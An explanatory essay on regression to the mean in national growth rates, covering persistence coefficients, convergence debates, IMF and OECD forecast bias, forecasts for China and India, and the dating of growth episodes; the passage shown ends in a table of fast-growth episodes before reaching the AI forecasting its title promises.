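# Regression to the mean in fast growth rates, and what it implies for forecasts of AI progress

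## Regression to the mean and growth rates

Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases selected for an extreme value to be closer to the average when measured again. It matters when forecasting how fast something will grow after a period of unusually fast growth. One approach, extrapolation, assumes the recent rate will continue. The opposite approach ignores the recent rate and predicts the average for things of that kind. Economists have compared both with the growth records of countries and found that the best forecast was closer to the average than to the recent rate. Whether that finding also applies to companies, technologies or artificial intelligence depends partly on what regression to the mean is, which people often misunderstand.

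Regression to the mean here applies to growth rates, not levels. A level is the size of a quantity at one moment, such as a country's output per person, and a growth rate is the proportional change in that quantity per year. An economy whose growth drops from 8% to 4% keeps its earlier gains and is still expanding. But small differences in the rate compound into large differences in the level. At 2% a year a quantity doubles in 35 years, and at 8% it doubles in nine. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2013) estimates that the combined output of China and India would rise by $56 trillion if both countries kept up their 2000–10 growth for another two decades. If their growth fell back toward the average as much as countries' growth usually does, the gain would be $42 trillion smaller.

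### From Galton's heights to a forecasting formula

The idea comes from Francis Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), which compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. Galton multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to put the sexes on one scale, then averaged each couple's heights into a single "mid-parent" height. Tall couples had tall children, but on average the children were only two-thirds as far from the population mean of 68¼ inches as their parents were. So a couple 3 inches above the mean had children who averaged 2 inches above it. The children of short couples were similarly closer to the mean than their parents.

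A simple model shows where such a fraction comes from. Suppose that each country's growth over a decade has two components besides the general average:

observed growth = mean + lasting part + passing part

The lasting part of a country's growth rate is specific to that country and carries over into the next decade. The passing part is everything that will not repeat, such as a commodity boom, a recovery from war, or an error in the statistics. It averages zero across countries, and its value in one decade does not predict its value in the next. In the 1940s, the economists Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets divided personal incomes into permanent and transitory components in the same way. Friedman (1992) recalled in *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* that they did this to avoid misreading regression to the mean.

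Nobody observes the two parts separately. A forecaster who sees 8% growth where the mean is 2% knows only that together they come to six points. The best guess at the split depends on which part usually varies more. If countries differ greatly in their lasting parts and luck is minor, most of the six points will probably last. If luck dominates, most will vanish. The persistence coefficient puts a number on this:

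coefficient = variance of lasting part ÷ (variance of lasting part + variance of passing part)

The reason is that two decades of growth in the same country have only the lasting part in common. The covariance between the decades therefore equals the variance of the lasting part, and dividing it by the total variance gives the slope of the best straight line for predicting the second decade from the first. That line is the forecast:

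forecast = mean + coefficient × (observed − mean)

A coefficient of 1 means growth continues at its observed rate, and a coefficient of 0 means it returns fully to the average. Pritchett and Summers estimate a coefficient of about 0.3 for countries one decade ahead. With a mean of 2% and observed growth of 8%, the forecast is 2 + 0.3 × (8 − 2) = 3.8%. After 20 years, a quantity growing at 3.8% is 2.1 times its starting level, compared with 4.7 times at 8%.

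| Persistence coefficient | Forecast growth per year | Doubling time | Level after 20 years (start = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0% | 35 years | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.8% | 19 years | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 14 years | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8.0% | 9 years | 4.7 |

The 3.8% is the centre of a wide range. Pritchett and Summers give the standard deviation of growth across countries as 2 percentage points. With a coefficient of 0.3, outcomes would scatter around the forecast with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, barely less than the 2 points for a forecast made without knowing the country's past growth. If growth rates followed a bell curve, a country growing at 8% would have roughly one chance in seventy of growing at least that fast over the next decade. Among a hundred and fifty countries, a few such runs would not be surprising over a long enough record.

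The example also assumes that growth stays at 3.8% for two decades, which is right only if the lasting part does not fade. If it does fade, so that the gap shrinks to 0.3 of its size every decade, growth in the second decade is about 2.5% and the final level is 1.9 times the starting level. The country estimates weaken with distance, to 0.2 or less when the forecast skips a decade, so 2.1 times is, if anything, slightly too high.

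The slope of the forecasting line is in general the correlation between the two measurements multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations, later over earlier. Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello (2026), in *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, illustrate this with heights. A correlation of 0.5, with standard deviations of 2 inches for parents and 2.8 for children, gives a slope of 0.7. In the simple model above, the spread stays the same, so the slope equals the correlation. If growth rates are more spread out in the later period, the slope is higher than the correlation, and if the spread grows enough, the slope can reach 1 or more. Regression to the mean still takes place in that case, but only in the sense that the second value lies fewer standard deviations from its own mean than the first did from its own, as Healy and Goldstein (1978) explain in *Regression to the mean*.

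### Convergence between poor and rich countries

Convergence is the tendency of poorer countries to grow faster than richer ones. It relates a country's growth rate to its level of income, whereas the persistence coefficient relates its growth rate to an earlier growth rate. Convergence and regression to the mean should both speed up growth in a poor country that has been stagnating. In a poor country that has been growing at 8%, convergence pushes growth up and regression to the mean pushes it down. For this reason, Pritchett and Summers included separate terms for past growth and initial income in some of their forecasts.

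Regression to the mean is easy to confuse with convergence because it can also make group averages draw together. Friedman traced the mistake to a 1933 book by Horace Secrist, *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*, which purported to show that firms were converging in size. Secrist had grouped firms by their values in the first year and watched the group averages draw together. The statistician Harold Hotelling replied that the averages would spread apart if the same firms were grouped by their values in the last year. A firm with a high value in the first year probably had some good luck that year that didn't last. Hotelling's own test for convergence was whether the variance among individual firms had fallen.

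Friedman found the same problem in work on 16 industrial countries. Growth from 1950 to 1979 was faster in the countries with lower output per hour in 1950, which a reviewer took as confirmation of convergence. When Friedman plotted growth against output per hour in 1979 instead, Japan and the United States still fitted the pattern, but the other countries showed no significant relation. Friedman did think the countries had converged, because the spread of their incomes had narrowed, but objected to using the first plot as evidence.

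The correlation between growth and income depends on which year's income is used. If log incomes at two dates have the same spread and a correlation below 1, growth (the later log income minus the earlier one) must correlate negatively with the earlier income and positively with the later one, even though incomes have not converged. Growth can correlate negatively with *final* income only if the spread has narrowed.

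Danny Quah took the criticism further in *Galton's Fallacy and Tests of the Convergence Hypothesis* (1993), using a dynamic version of the problem to show that a regression of growth on initial income can yield a coefficient of any sign while the distribution of incomes stays unchanged. Using more direct methods, Quah found that countries tended to diverge. This need not conflict with Friedman's finding, because Friedman's 16 countries were all industrialized. Bliss (1999), in *Galton's Fallacy and Economic Convergence*, pointed out that Friedman and Quah meant different things by the fallacy, and dismissed Friedman's argument about final incomes. Cannon and Duck (2000) defended that argument in a reply with the same title as Bliss's paper, and the algebra above supports their defense.

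### Ceilings and downward forces

Growth also slows when a quantity nears a ceiling, as in the S-curves that many people expect of technologies. Once nearly every household owns a telephone, for example, sales of new lines would slow even if luck had never affected them. Regression to the mean, by contrast, shows up in the next period however far the quantity is from a ceiling, and it raises the forecast for slow growers as much as it lowers the forecast for fast ones. Economists have had a similar argument about the "middle-income trap", the idea that countries stall once they reach a middling income. Pritchett and Summers doubt that the trap exists apart from regression to the mean. A country that grows fast for long enough will reach a middling income, so when its growth returns to normal, the income level can look like the cause of the slowdown.

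Regression to the mean also appears when we look backwards in time, so it does not require a force that drags fast growers down. Galton encouraged the idea of such a force by comparing regression to a spring pulling against a weight, and he explained regression by inheritance from remote ancestors, which he thought diluted the parents' contribution as water dilutes wine. But in his own table, men 3 inches above the mean had parents who averaged only 1 inch above it, and a son's height cannot affect his parents' height. Likewise, the countries that grew fastest in this decade had average growth nearer the mean in the previous decade.

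Regression can occur when nothing has changed. In *Errors of Measurement*, Bland (2017) describes a practical class in which two classmates measured each of 185 students' pulses. The average was about 73 beats a minute. Students whose first reading was close to 60 averaged 66 on the second, purely because the readings contained errors. Measurement error is only one source of regression. Healy and Goldstein attribute regression to everything that keeps the correlation below 1, including real fluctuations and real differences in how individuals develop, and they think that "merely a statistical artefact" is rarely a fair description. When a country's growth falls from 8% to 4%, something in the economy has usually happened. The regression formula gives the average size of the fall but doesn't identify the cause, so the fall alone doesn't show that a government that took office at the peak is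 to blame.

Countries' growth rates do not bunch ever more tightly around 2%, because each decade has its exceptional growers. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 untreated people on two occasions, with the same average and spread both times. The 285 people with high pressure on the first occasion averaged more than 2 points lower on the second. The population was no healthier, because other people had moved into the high range. A doctor who re-examined only the original 285 would miss them. Similarly, someone who follows only the last decade's fastest-growing countries misses the ones that replace them.

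### What a forecaster has to know first

The formula requires the average growth rate of a population of comparable cases, which forecasters call a reference class, as well as the growth rate of the case itself. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguish knowledge about the particular case from knowledge about outcomes in similar cases, which is the base rate. They found that people, including experts, give the base rate too little weight. They recommend a forecast between the class average and the value that the case itself suggests, and closer to the average the less predictable such outcomes are.

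The forecast depends on the choice of reference class, which is a matter of judgement. Healy and Goldstein give the example of a father who is 180 cm tall, with a correlation of 0.5 between the heights of fathers and sons. If the population mean is 160 cm, the son's expected height is 170 cm. If the father belongs to a social class that averages 166 cm, the son's expected height rises to 173 cm. Similarly, suppose the country growing at 8% belongs to a region that averages 4%, not 2%. With the coefficient still at 0.3, the growth forecast rises from 3.8% to 5.2%, and the projected level after 20 years rises from 2.1 to 2.8 times the starting level. The coefficient may well change too, since a narrower class leaves out some of the lasting differences between countries.

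Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every major interpretation of probability, not only the frequentist one. Kahneman and Tversky observe that a broad class gives a better estimate of the distribution but may mix cases that have little in common, while a narrow class resembles the case at hand but may contain no case as extreme.

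Estimating the coefficient requires measuring many cases in at least two periods each. We can't tell from one fast decade in one country how much of the growth was luck. Without repeated measurements, a forecaster can still choose a coefficient, but it is a guess about persistence. Countries are a good place to begin because repeated measurements exist for them. Pritchett and Summers had growth rates for 142 countries in successive decades.

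## How well one decade's growth predicts the next

In the early 1990s, most research on why some countries grow faster than others focused on lasting features such as schooling, political stability and trade policy. Easterly, Kremer and colleagues (1993) pointed out in *Good Policy or Good Luck?* that these features hardly change from one decade to the next, while growth rates change a great deal, so the features cannot account for most of the differences in growth.

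Easterly and colleagues measured growth in output per worker over the 1960s, the 1970s and 1980–88 in a main sample of 100 countries. The correlation between a country's growth in the 1960s and in the 1970s was 0.21, and between the 1970s and the 1980s it was 0.31. Squaring these correlations shows that growth in one decade accounts for at most a tenth of the variation between countries in the next. The country characteristics usually used to explain growth, such as school enrolment and government consumption, were more stable, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 across the same decades. Easterly and colleagues also combined these characteristics into a single index of predicted growth, in case changes in some offset changes in others, and the index was about as stable as its parts.

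A few famous cases make growth look steadier than it is. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Botswana grew fast both before and after 1973, and leaving out these five halves the already low correlation between growth in one period and the next. In the rich countries of the OECD, the correlation was 0.73 between the 1960s and the 1970s, but only 0.07 between the 1970s and the 1980s. The correlation was also low over longer periods, at 0.12 for successive 30-year periods between 1870 and 1988 in 23 countries. That figure is uncertain, because in a set of 16 industrial countries the correlation between neighbouring periods went from 0.38 to −0.35 and back to 0.46.

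### Bad data and bad luck

Data errors alone could produce this result. If a statistical office overstates output in 1970, growth looks too fast in the decade ending that year and too slow in the decade starting from it, which lowers the correlation between the two. Easterly and colleagues checked for this by leaving a gap of one or more years between the periods, so that no single bad figure could affect both. If shared errors had been important, the correlation would have risen, but it stayed the same or fell. They added that some errors raise the correlation instead, since a government that always exaggerates growth makes it look more consistent than it is.

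Among the shocks studied, the most important was a change in the terms of trade, meaning the prices of a country's exports relative to those of its imports. In the 1980s, a country whose terms of trade improved by 1% of GDP a year grew about 0.85 percentage points a year faster. This effect is surprisingly large because GDP in constant prices excludes the price gain itself, and saving the whole windfall would have added only about 0.2 points. Labour and capital probably also moved into the favoured industries. Wars mattered less in most countries, though Uganda's civil war reduced its growth by an estimated 3 points a year in the 1970s.

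Among 80 countries with full data, policy variables explained more of the remaining variation in growth than shocks did in the 1970s (26% against 14%), but less in the 1980s (10% against 15%). It is more informative to split each country's predicted growth into a part due to shocks and a part due to everything else. The correlation between the two decades was −0.08 for the part due to shocks and 0.63 for the rest, as expected if both lasting features and passing luck affect growth. Shocks also distort the evidence on policy. Economists often treat a high black-market premium on foreign currency as a sign of bad government, but the premium also rises when export prices collapse. Allowing for shocks cut the premium's estimated effect on growth in the 1980s by about half.

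How much this says about luck in the long run depends on the theory of growth. In the simple model of the previous section, each country has its own lasting growth rate. If a third of the variance in growth over one decade is lasting, averaging over several decades washes out some of the luck, and the lasting share over *n* decades becomes

*n*ρ ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the persistence coefficient. For three decades and a coefficient of one-third, that is 0.6. So even a perfect measure of every country's policies would leave 40% of the differences in 30-year growth unexplained.

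In Easterly and colleagues' second theory, technology spreads around the world and every country has the same long-run growth rate. Good policies raise a country's *level* of income relative to others, and the country grows fast only while it moves up to that level. Growth rates can therefore show little persistence from one decade to the next even if luck matters little in the long run. The stability of income rankings supports this theory, since output per person in 1960 and in 1988 had a correlation of 0.92. The American states also support it. They probably all lie near their long-run income levels, and their growth rates in the 1970s and in the 1980s had a correlation of −0.68. In this theory, a country that suddenly adopts much better policies can grow fast for decades because it starts far below its new level. Easterly and colleagues thought that something like this might have happened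 in East Asia.

### Two more decades of data

Two of the same economists, Pritchett and Summers, returned to the question twenty years later with data up to 2010. They measured growth in output per person, and their results for adjacent decades were similar to the earlier ones.

| Decades compared | Correlation | Persistence coefficient | Share of variance explained | Countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
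| 1950s and 1960s | 0.36 | 0.38 | 13% | 66 |
| 1960s and 1970s | 0.34 | 0.38 | 12% | 108 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 0.34 | 0.32 | 11% | 142 |
| 1980s and 1990s | 0.36 | 0.29 | 13% | 142 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 0.24 | 0.21 | 6% | 142 |

Countries' growth in the 1970s had almost no correlation with their growth in the 2000s (−0.02). Using 20-year periods, which smooth out business cycles, raised the correlation only to between 0.26 and 0.46. Pritchett and Summers also ran regressions for different years, measuring past growth over 10, 15 or 20 years and controlling for income. The coefficient on past growth averaged 0.33, and the regressions explained an average of 14% of the variance in later growth.

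The average coefficient covers both booms and slumps, but booms persisted more. When Pritchett and Summers estimated separate coefficients for countries above and below the mean, leaving out China and India, the averages for 1980–2011 were 0.44 for fast growers and 0.07 for slow growers. A slump was almost no help in predicting the next decade's growth, while fast growers kept nearly half of their lead over the mean. Using the coefficient for fast growers raises the previous section's forecast for a country growing at 8% from 3.8% to 4.6%. But the difference was not stable, and in the latest years of the data booms persisted no more than slumps did.

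There is only weak evidence that growth persists more in large countries like China and India, which are less likely than small ones to depend on one crop or one mine. Pritchett and Summers found that growth persisted *less* in larger countries, although no country in their estimate was nearly as populous as China or India. Ho and Mauro (2016), in *Growth—Now and Forever?*, weighted countries by GDP and got a coefficient of 0.31, the same as without weights.

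### Why Denmark looked predictable

The leading economies have grown smoothly over the long run, which seems to contradict this. Pritchett and Summers give the example of Denmark, where income per person was $3,891 in 1910 (in inflation-adjusted dollars) and grew 1.9% a year between 1890 and 1916. Extending that rate to 2010 gives $23,212, just over 1% below the actual figure of $23,513.

The forecast looks more accurate than it is because the calculation compounds the 1910 income over only 94 years, as if it were the income of 1916. Over the full hundred years, the forecast is about $26,000, which is 11% too high. That is still close, but it isn't evidence for extrapolation over regression to the mean, because Denmark's growth was already near the world mean of about 2%. If a country grows at 1.9% and the mean is 2%, the forecast growth rate lies between them whatever the persistence coefficient.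 Comparing the two methods requires a country whose growth is far from the mean.

The example also involves some selection, because today's leading economies are by definition the ones whose growth held up. Argentina was about as rich as France or Germany in 1890, and a forecaster then would have had little reason to group it separately.

### The forecast for China and India

Pritchett and Summers applied their estimates to the two countries where the choice of method mattered most. In 2000–10, output per person grew by 9.7% a year in China and 6.0% in India. The forecasting equation came from a regression of all 142 countries' growth in the 2000s on their growth in the 1990s and their income at the start. In percentage points, it is

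next decade's growth = 6.8 + 0.329 × past growth − 0.6 × log of income per person

The last term allows for convergence. Because it subtracts more from rich countries than from poor ones, it helped both China and India.

For China in 2013–23, past growth contributes 0.329 × 9.74 = 3.20 points. The income term subtracts 4.99 points, a value inferred from the published forecast because the printed coefficient of 0.6 is rounded. The forecast is therefore 6.80 + 3.20 − 4.99 = 5.01%. For the following decade, that 5.01% is used as past growth and contributes only 1.65 points. China is also richer by then, so the income term subtracts 5.17 points, and the forecast falls to 3.28%. Most of the fall in the second decade therefore comes from using the first forecast as past growth. The same steps for India give 4.2% and then 3.9%.

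Pritchett and Summers combined these rates with the United Nations' population projections to calculate total output. They started from 2013 GDP of $8.9 trillion for China and $1.8 trillion for India, at fixed prices and exchange rates.

| Assumption about growth per person | China, 2013–23 and 2023–33 | China's GDP in 2033 | India, 2013–23 and 2023–33 | India's GDP in 2033 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
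| Growth of 2000–10 continues | 9.7%, 9.7% | $60.0 trillion | 6.0%, 6.0% | $6.8 trillion |
| 7% growth | 7.0%, 7.0% | $36.2 trillion | 7.0%, 7.0% | $8.2 trillion |
| Regression on past growth and income | 5.0%, 3.3% | $21.1 trillion | 4.2%, 3.9% | $4.7 trillion |
| Full return to the mean | 2.0%, 2.0% | $13.9 trillion | 2.0%, 2.0% | $3.1 trillion |

The $60 trillion figure is a benchmark that few forecasters believed in by 2013, though in 2010 the economic historian Robert Fogel had predicted a Chinese GDP of $123 trillion by 2040. Mainstream forecasts were closer to the second row. The OECD expected growth per person of 6.6% a year in China and 6.7% in India from 2011 to 2030. The World Bank, in a joint study with a Chinese government research centre, expected China's output per worker to grow by 8.3% a year at first, slowing to 6.2% by 2021–25. Even these forecasts assumed that China would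 keep most of its lead over the average country. The regression on 20-year data predicted 3.9% for China, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so two decades of 7% growth would be about two standard errors above that prediction.

### Do official forecasters extrapolate too much?

China and India might have been unusual cases, so Pritchett and Summers tested the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 185 countries. They regressed the growth that the IMF forecast in October 2013 for 2014–18 on each country's growth over the previous ten years, and the slope was 0.48. With actual growth, comparing 2004–08 with 1993–2002, the slope was 0.26. On these numbers, the IMF expected nearly twice as much of a country's lead or lag to last as had lasted in the past.

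The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the historical slope comes from a single pair of periods and has a standard error of 0.13. A true slope of 0.48 would be within two standard errors of it. Pritchett and Summers also note that past growth explained 26% of the variation in the forecasts and only 4% of the variation in outcomes. But even the best possible forecasts would show a gap of that kind, because outcomes are affected by wars, price collapses and other events that forecasters can't predict.

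Ho and Mauro had better data: 308 projections, each covering 20 years, for 70 developing countries. IMF and World Bank staff prepared them from 2006 onward to judge whether governments could carry their debts. At ten years, the slope of forecast growth on past growth was 0.37, compared with 0.31 in the historical data, a much smaller gap than in the IMF's five-year forecasts. The intercepts differed more. For a country with no growth in the past decade, the staff forecast 2.2%, while the historical relation gives 1.3%.

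These figures suggest that extrapolation explains the smaller part of the staff's optimism. A country that had grown at the sample average of 2.4% got a staff forecast of 3.1%, while the historical relation gives 2.0%. About 0.9 points of that 1.1-point gap are there whatever the country's past growth, and only 0.14 points come from the steeper slope. For a country that had been growing at 6%, the slope accounts for about 0.4 points out of 1.3. Ho and Mauro advise against separating the two sources so strictly, since different teams wrote the forecasts. Still, the pattern suggests that the staff were hopeful about nearly everyone, expecting fast growers to stay fast and slow growers to recover to above the average.

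Forecasts by the OECD and by Consensus Forecasts, a firm that averages the views of private economists, were too high by a similar amount. The OECD used one model for all countries, while the IMF and World Bank have a team for each, so the bias is unlikely to come from one institution's method. Ho and Mauro (2015) suggest some reasons for it in a shorter article in *Prognosis*. A forecaster who predicts a sharp slowdown has to justify it, which is hard when nothing in the country has visibly changed. Forecasters are also unlikely to assume that a country just out of a civil war will have another. And official forecasters often assume that governments will carry out promised reforms.

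These comparisons are all with a statistical model, because few long-range forecasts are old enough to compare with actual growth. Ho and Mauro did check the IMF's published forecasts for 188 countries against actual growth. They excluded forecasts made from 2008 on, so that the financial crisis would not dominate, and found that the rest were too high by an average of 0.06 percentage points for the current year, 0.2 for the next year and about 0.34 for three to five years ahead. In a separate comparison that included the crisis years, the IMF's median error five years ahead was an overestimate of 0.34 points, while the historical relation's was an underestimate of 0.08. Some of the relation's advantage comes from hindsight, because it was estimated from data up to 2010, which overlapped with the outcomes. A median error near zero also doesn't mean that the typical miss was small.

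There is less evidence on ten-year forecasts. The IMF (2019) reported that global growth forecasts made a decade earlier were too high in every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010. Those years include the financial crisis and its aftermath, so the ten overestimates are closer to one independent error than to ten.

Two statements in this work could mislead readers who use the numbers. The shorter article describes a coefficient of 0.3 as a 30% chance that a country keeps its old growth rate and a 70% chance that it drops to the world average. But the coefficient describes the average outcome, and most countries end up at neither rate. The longer article predicts that a country growing at 6% will grow at 1.26 + 0.31 × 6 = 3.1% in the next decade, with a 95% range of 2.7% to 3.5%. That range can only describe uncertainty about the average outcome for such countries, because individual countries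 vary much more widely.

### What happened after 2013

Official national accounts put growth per person over the first decade of the China and India forecast, 2013 to 2023, at roughly 5.5% a year in China and just under 5% in India. Who was right depends on the end year chosen.

| Growth per person, per year | China, 2014–18 | India, 2014–18 | China, 2013–23 | India, 2013–23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
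| Outcome (approximate) | 6.4% | 6% | 5.5% | just under 5% |
| Regression forecast (for 2013–23) | 5.0% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| IMF, October 2013 | 6.5% | 5.1% | – | – |
| OECD, 2012 (average for 2011–30) | 6.6% | 6.7% | 6.6% | 6.7% |
| Growth of 2000–10 continues | 9.7% | 6.0% | 9.7% | 6.0% |

The official forecasters did better than the regression over the first five years. The IMF's forecast was almost exactly right for China and too low for India, while the regression was too low for both by well over a percentage point. Extending India's growth rate from the 2000s would have been about the best forecast available for India. Over the full ten years, the regression was closer than the OECD's forecast, by about half a point for China and by more for India.

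The later years include the pandemic, which lowered output nearly everywhere. This brought growth closer to forecasts that had been too low before 2020, but it has little to do with fast growers moving back toward the average, since the average fell too. Measured against a mean of 2%, China kept about 45% of its earlier lead and India about 70%. Both are above the general coefficient of 0.3, and China's is almost exactly the 0.44 that Pritchett and Summers found for booms. Neither result is surprising, because growth in single countries varies by nearly two percentage points around any such forecast, and two countries are far too few to revise a coefficient estimated from 142.

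Paul Hubbard, an Australian Treasury economist writing in East Asia Forum in 2014, had objected that the regression left out the institutional changes behind China's growth. China in 1978 was poorer per person than the United States had been in 1820, and a forecaster relying on regression to the mean in the 1970s would have missed the growth that followed the reforms. Hubbard expected growth to slow, but thought that a country still so far behind the leaders would not settle at 2% or 3% soon. Hubbard was right about the first decade. The point about the 1970s is also fair, but it applies equally to extrapolation, because China's growth before the reforms did not indicate how fast it would grow after them.

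The equation's income term was already a rough version of Hubbard's argument. Pritchett and Summers also estimated a version without that term: 2.3 + 0.205 × past growth. It gives 4.3% for China and 3.5% for India, both more than a percentage point below actual growth. So the forecast came as close as it did partly because it allowed for poor countries catching up.

### Whether poor countries now catch up

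That allowance was recent. When Pritchett and Summers estimated a similar equation for growth in the 1990s, the income term had the opposite sign, so poorer countries had slightly lower expected growth. They called the term for the 2000s unusually large by historical standards, and estimated that in the latest data it added 1.5 points to China's predicted growth and 2 points to India's. A forecaster who considered the 2000s unrepresentative would have left the term out.

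Later work suggests that it was more than chance. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) compares countries' incomes in successive starting years with their growth over the following ten years. Incomes diverged at 0.5% a year from 1985 to 1995 but converged at 0.7% a year from 2005 to 2015. At that later rate, a country with a tenth of a rich country's income would grow about 1.6 percentage points a year faster. Removing countries rich in natural resources did not change the result, so high commodity prices are an unlikely explanation.

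*The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) found the same change in three data sets, with convergence appearing for periods that start after the mid-1990s. It estimates slower convergence, however. At the pace of 2000–2019, the average developing country would need about 170 years to close half the gap between its income and its long-run level. *Everything You Know about Cross-Country Convergence Is (Now) Wrong*, an earlier piece by the same economists for the Center for Global Development, found that 65% of the countries with low incomes in 1990 had since grown faster than the average rich country.

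Patel and colleagues also report that growth within developing countries has become less volatile and more persistent, most of all in middle-income countries. The share of low-income countries with negative average growth fell from 42% in the 1980s to 16% in the 2010s. The paper presents these findings as a change from what Easterly and colleagues described in 1993. If fewer countries suffer disasters, the temporary part of growth varies less and the persistence coefficient should rise. But the table above shows no such rise up to 2010, since the coefficient between the 1990s and the 2000s was the lowest of the five. Both results can be true, because steadier growth inside each country raises the coefficient only if lasting differences *between* countries do not shrink at the same time. Convergence in policies could well have shrunk them. Kremer and colleagues found that most of the policies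 and institutions they could compare had become more alike since 1985.

Acemoglu and Molina dispute that the world has changed. In *Converging to Converge?*, they reanalysed the data and attributed the results of Kremer and colleagues to the lack of country fixed effects, which are terms that give each country its own long-run path. Kremer and colleagues had defended leaving these terms out, arguing that they absorb the differences between rich and poor countries that a test of convergence is about. Leaving them out seems more useful for forecasting, because a separate path for each country has to be estimated from that country's own few decades of data, which makes it hard again to tell lasting growth from luck.

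Researchers also disagree about where the convergence came from. Patel and colleagues attribute most of it to faster growth in poor countries. Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, estimated the income that each country's investment, population and education would support, and found that countries above that level tended to grow slowly afterwards. By this estimate, close to a third of the convergence between 1960 and 2019 came from slower growth in rich economies. That part doesn't raise growth in poor countries, so a forecaster who added the whole convergence rate to China's or India's growth would be adding too much.

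More recent figures suggest that poor countries are catching up more slowly. The World Bank's June 2026 outlook, as summarized in Business Times Uganda's *World Bank Warns Nearly Half of Developing Economies Are Falling Behind*, found that almost half of developing economies had failed to narrow their income gap with rich countries since 2019. Research at the University of Manchester's Global Development Institute found that inequality among the countries of the Global South stopped falling around 2015. Kremer and colleagues had warned against extending a 25-year trend, because incomes had generally diverged for centuries before it. If the income term shrinks again, the next forecast for a fast-growing poor country will lose much of the point or two that the term added for China and India.

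## How long fast national growth lasts and how it ends

The correlation between countries' growth rates in one decade and the next depends on when the decades begin. Output per person in Brazil grew 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all until 2002. An average for 1975–85 would mix five years of the boom with five of the slump, so it wouldn't describe either period well. Some economists therefore divide each country's history into growth episodes, which are the periods between marked changes in its growth rate. They then study how long the fast episodes last and what follows them.

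### How economists date the breaks

Most of this work uses a method devised by the econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron. To find a single break, the method splits the country's record at every possible year, fits an average growth rate to each side, and keeps the split with the smallest total squared error. It then repeats this for two breaks, three breaks and so on. Extra breaks nearly always improve the fit, so a statistical test checks whether each one improves it by more than chance would.

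Jones and Olken (2007), in *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth*, applied the method to 125 countries and found 73 breaks in 48 of them, 43 downward and 30 upward. When they tested it on simulated 40-year records with a planted break, it detected 91% of breaks that were twice the standard deviation of the yearly fluctuations, but only 24% of breaks that were half the standard deviation. The method therefore misses many real changes in countries with erratic growth. In *Looking for a Break*, Kar, Pritchett and colleagues show that the test finds a break in Canada in 1979, when growth changed by about one percentage point. In China it finds only the break around 1977, and misses the collapse of 1960 and the recovery of 1968 because growth was so volatile during the Great Leap Forward.

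Kar and colleagues still searched for the best-fitting break dates, but replaced the statistical test with a minimum size for each break. Episodes must last at least eight years, so that droughts and business cycles do not count. The first break in a country's record must change growth by more than 2 percentage points. After that, a break must change growth by at least 3 points if it reverses the direction of the previous one, or at least 1 point if it continues in the same direction. They found 314 breaks, about half of them upward.

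Brazil shows how the rule works and how fragile it can be. The search identified possible breaks in 1967, 1980, 1992 and 2002. Growth rose from 3.7% to 6.3% in 1967 and fell to −1.1% in 1980, so both breaks count. In 1992 it rose to 1.4%, a reversal of 2.5 points, which is too small to count. In 2002 it rose to 2.5%, and Kar and colleagues accepted this as a further acceleration of more than 1 point, even though they had just rejected the 1992 acceleration. Compared with average growth of about zero over 1980–2002, the 2002 change is a reversal of 2.5 points and should also be rejected. Using newer data and a five-year minimum, Grinis (2017) found in *Trend Growth Durations & Shifts* that Brazil's 1992 break counted if the search allowed seven breaks but disappeared if it allowed eight.

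### How fast growth begins

Spells of fast growth are common. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2005), in *Growth Accelerations*, looked for cases in which annual growth in output per person rose by at least 2 percentage points, to at least 3.5%, and stayed there for eight years. Output also had to pass its earlier peak, which ruled out simple recoveries. They found 83 cases between 1957 and 1992, with an average rise in growth of 4.7 percentage points. A typical country had about a 25% chance of starting one in any given decade. Using a five-year window instead of eight raised the count to 125, and using a ten-year window lowered it to 37.

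Jones and Olken found that 90% of countries had grown faster than the United States over at least one ten-year period, including 76% of those in sub-Saharan Africa. If nearly every country has a good decade at some point, a single good decade does little to distinguish one country from another.

Accelerations are also hard to predict. Only 14.5% of those in Hausmann and colleagues' list came with or soon after an economic liberalization, and fewer than one in five liberalizations led to an acceleration. Their main statistical model combined reform, changes of political regime and jumps in export prices. Its average predicted probability was 10% for the accelerations that happened, compared with 6.6% across all cases.

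Growth tends to stop for different reasons than it starts. Jones and Olken compared average conditions before and after each break. When growth sped up, trade as a share of GDP rose by about a quarter, while faster capital accumulation explained only 7% of the change in growth. When growth slowed, trade showed no systematic change, but weaker capital accumulation explained 32% of the slowdown. Inflation rose in 33 of the 39 slowdowns with data, currencies lost value, and armed conflict increased. A boom could therefore end while its original cause persists. However, the comparisons use averages over whole episodes, so they do not show whether inflation rose before growth fell.

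### Twenty-eight episodes above 6%

Pritchett and Summers used the breaks found by Kar and colleagues to list every episode up to 2010 in which an acceleration took growth per person above 6% a year. A rate of 6% is about two standard deviations above the average for all countries.

| Country | Years | Length | Growth during | Growth in next episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan | 1962–94 | 32 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
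| South Korea | 1962–82 | 20 | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| China | 1991– | 19, unfinished | 8.6% | – |
| Ireland | 1987–2002 | 15 | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| China | 1977–91 | 14 | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| Greece | 1960–73 | 13 | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| Singapore | 1968–80 | 12 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Cambodia | 1998– | 12, unfinished | 6.4% | – |
| Japan | 1959–70 | 11 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| Chile | 1986–97 | 11 | 6.2% | 2.8% |
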